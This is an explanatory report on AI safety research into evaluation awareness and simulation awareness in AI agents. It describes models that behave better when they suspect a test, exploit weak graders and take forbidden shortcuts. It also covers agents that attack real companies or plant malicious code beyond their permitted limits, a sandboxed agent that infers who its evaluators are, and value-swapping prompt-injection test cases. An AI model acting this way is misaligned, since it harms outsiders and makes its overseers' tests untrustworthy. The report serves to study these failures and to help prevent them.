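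*Evaluation awareness* is an agent's suspicion that someone is testing its conduct, and *simulation awareness* is its belief that its surroundings are fake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), UK AISI's study of its own July incident, measures the two separately. Hacking exercises are normally simulated, and an agent can know this without suspecting that the testers are examining its conduct as well as its skill.

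### Better behaviour under suspicion

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Testers can't just exclude those cases, because hardly any would be left.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a result only if it changes what the agent does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) checked for this by adding one line to a task that contained a tempting, forbidden shortcut. The line, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but barely affected Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%).

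This was a few days' work on one environment, and its author calls it very tentative. The added line also told the model what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked partly as a reminder to behave. Still, the drop is large enough to cast doubt on Fable 5.2's good scores elsewhere. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a set of baited tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next-best model, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, which would mean it has mostly got better at avoiding recognisable traps.

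Järviniemi and colleagues had the same problem in a larger study. They ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises modelled on the July incident and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement over those few months is better conduct and how much is better detection of tests.

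An agent can also score well because it got stuck. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code either, but the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was practical obstacles, rather than the harm or the rules.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before release, and a model that recognised the bait as a test could pass without being any safer.

### Why voiced suspicion is a poor measure

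Testers usually look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but a model doesn't write down everything that influences it. In one set of exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation 2% of the time. When the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it described the exercise as at least partly such an evaluation in 45% of its answers. The question itself may have suggested the idea, so neither figure is a reliable measure of how often the model suspected an evaluation during the exercises.

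Anthropic also uses tools that try to read a model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. This is a serious omission, because readers can't correct a safety score without knowing both.

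The 96% for Mythos 5.2 has a different weakness, because it counts every case in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not the model believed it or acted on it. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that some models also say they are in a simulation during ordinary use, so the statement doesn't show that a model has detected anything.

### Replaying the incidents with different evidence

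The Claude break-ins raised the opposite question of whether the models attacked real companies because they mistook the internet for a simulation. If they did, better evidence that it was real should have stopped them.

Anthropic tested this by replaying each incident from a point shortly before a harmful step, as it had done with its staff's coding sessions. This time, the researchers edited the record to make the target look more real or more fake, then ran each version many times and compared the model's actions. In replays that lasted several turns, a second Claude model simulated the computer's responses, so nothing reached the internet.

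For Mythos 5, the edits changed what the model said much more than what it did. When it was about to commit to publishing malicious software, it said the target might be real in about 11% of replays without added realistic evidence and 88% with it. Yet it took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays whether the added evidence pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the software in 22% of replays.

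Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, so further proof made no difference. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% after the researchers added a registration record showing an established business. Denying permission had a far larger effect. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading rather than changing anything. A firmer note in the user's part of the conversation cut the rate to zero.

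The internal research model had stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. With a fictitious company name, it never stopped. When the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it always stopped. So the model would stop if it concluded that the target was real, but it rarely reached that conclusion without help. When told that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of finding that its original target had gone down.

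Mistaking the internet for a simulation therefore explains the research model's behaviour fairly well, Mythos 5's poorly and Opus 4.7's not at all.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the UK incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. In long tasks, an agent's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary. The researchers added facts to that summary showing that the project's maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm somebody. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section forbidding the attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

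The most likely reason that the 16 edits failed where Anthropic's single statement had worked is how recent the information was. Anthropic's statement was in the latest output, while the edited summary could be up to 50 turns old by the end of a run. Another of Anthropic's replays supports this explanation: a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it was three turns older. Anthropic's incident runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a rule stated once at the start may have little effect by the end.

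However, replays have a built-in bias because they start from a record in which the agent has already been misbehaving, so they partly measure whether a model continues that misbehavior. The edits can also conflict with the rest of the record, and Mythos 5 detected contradictions in one of the edited summaries.

### Imitating the Mythos 5 incident

Anthropic built a simulation to see what models do from a clean start. The agent receives a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted limits, on a simulated internet run by another model. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%.

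In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. A language model wrote the "human" messages, and if they read that way, or some other clumsy detail gave the simulation away, the conclusion was reasonable and the rates may be a poor guide to real systems. The model running the simulation also actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an agent in real use meets an impossible task with unclear limits.

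UK AISI found much lower rates than Anthropic for the same newer models, which shows how much the results depend on the set-up. Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of Anthropic's runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of AISI's. Some of that gap arises because Anthropic counted a fake identity alone as severely harmful, and the scenarios also differed. Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate of the Claude models in both tests. For the newer models, though, neither rate is a good guide to what they would do on a real network.

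Harmful actions still matter when the agent has correctly called the setting fake, because an agent that holds back only when it thinks a system is real is only as safe as its ability to tell real systems from fake ones. Mythos 5 was bad at this during its real incident, though apparently not for lack of knowledge. When Anthropic showed it the outputs from that incident one at a time, without the history, it judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident itself, it clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

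Training may encourage the mistake. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulated, so a model that is unsure may lean towards assuming that it is in a simulation. In some flawed computer-use exercises, where the intended solution was unavailable, Mythos 5 guessed passwords or entered invented card details and justified this by saying, correctly, that the website wasn't real. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of its training, and Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of the exercises.

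### Making test environments more realistic

The obvious remedy is to make tests look more realistic. When Seip and colleagues adapted cases from RedTeamCUA for their October 2026 paper, they removed hints that reveal the test setting, such as web addresses containing "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself. If a supposedly public forum has such an address, it is running on the agent's own machine, and the agent has good reason to doubt that it is real.

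The researchers also wrote 78 new cases in which the planted text only swaps a value that the user's task needs, such as a colleague's email address for a lookalike, and gives the agent no separate order. They designed these cases to get past defences that restrict what kind of answer an agent may take from a web page, but the cases also resemble ordinary fraud more than a typical injection test does. An unprotected agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna fell for 38.5% of them, the same share as for the cases adapted from RedTeamCUA.

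Replays are made realistic in a different way, by starting from a record of something that happened, but everything after the cut-off is made up. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay results because the model too readily described its surroundings as simulated. AISI did include Astra in the 100 exercises. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning included a claim that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and nobody knows how that rate would change if it believed the results were real.

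A capable agent can also find clues that its testers overlooked. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes running the OpenClaw assistant in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent named the institute, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

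Better copies of websites and more natural messages can remove clues like these, and they make it harder to excuse an agent that decides everything is fake. But they can't hide the test's basic design. A password left in plain view next to a task that can't be done without it looks like a trap on any desktop, and the test can't be run without that password.

Making tests more realistic does not help when an agent on a real system thinks it is in a simulation. The agent needs to behave the same way in both, as Anthropic says Claude should in its published principles. Training seems to help. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. The company released the other because its staff found it more usable, and now calls leaving out that training a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of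 such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The 12 scenarios used to measure this were also simulated.
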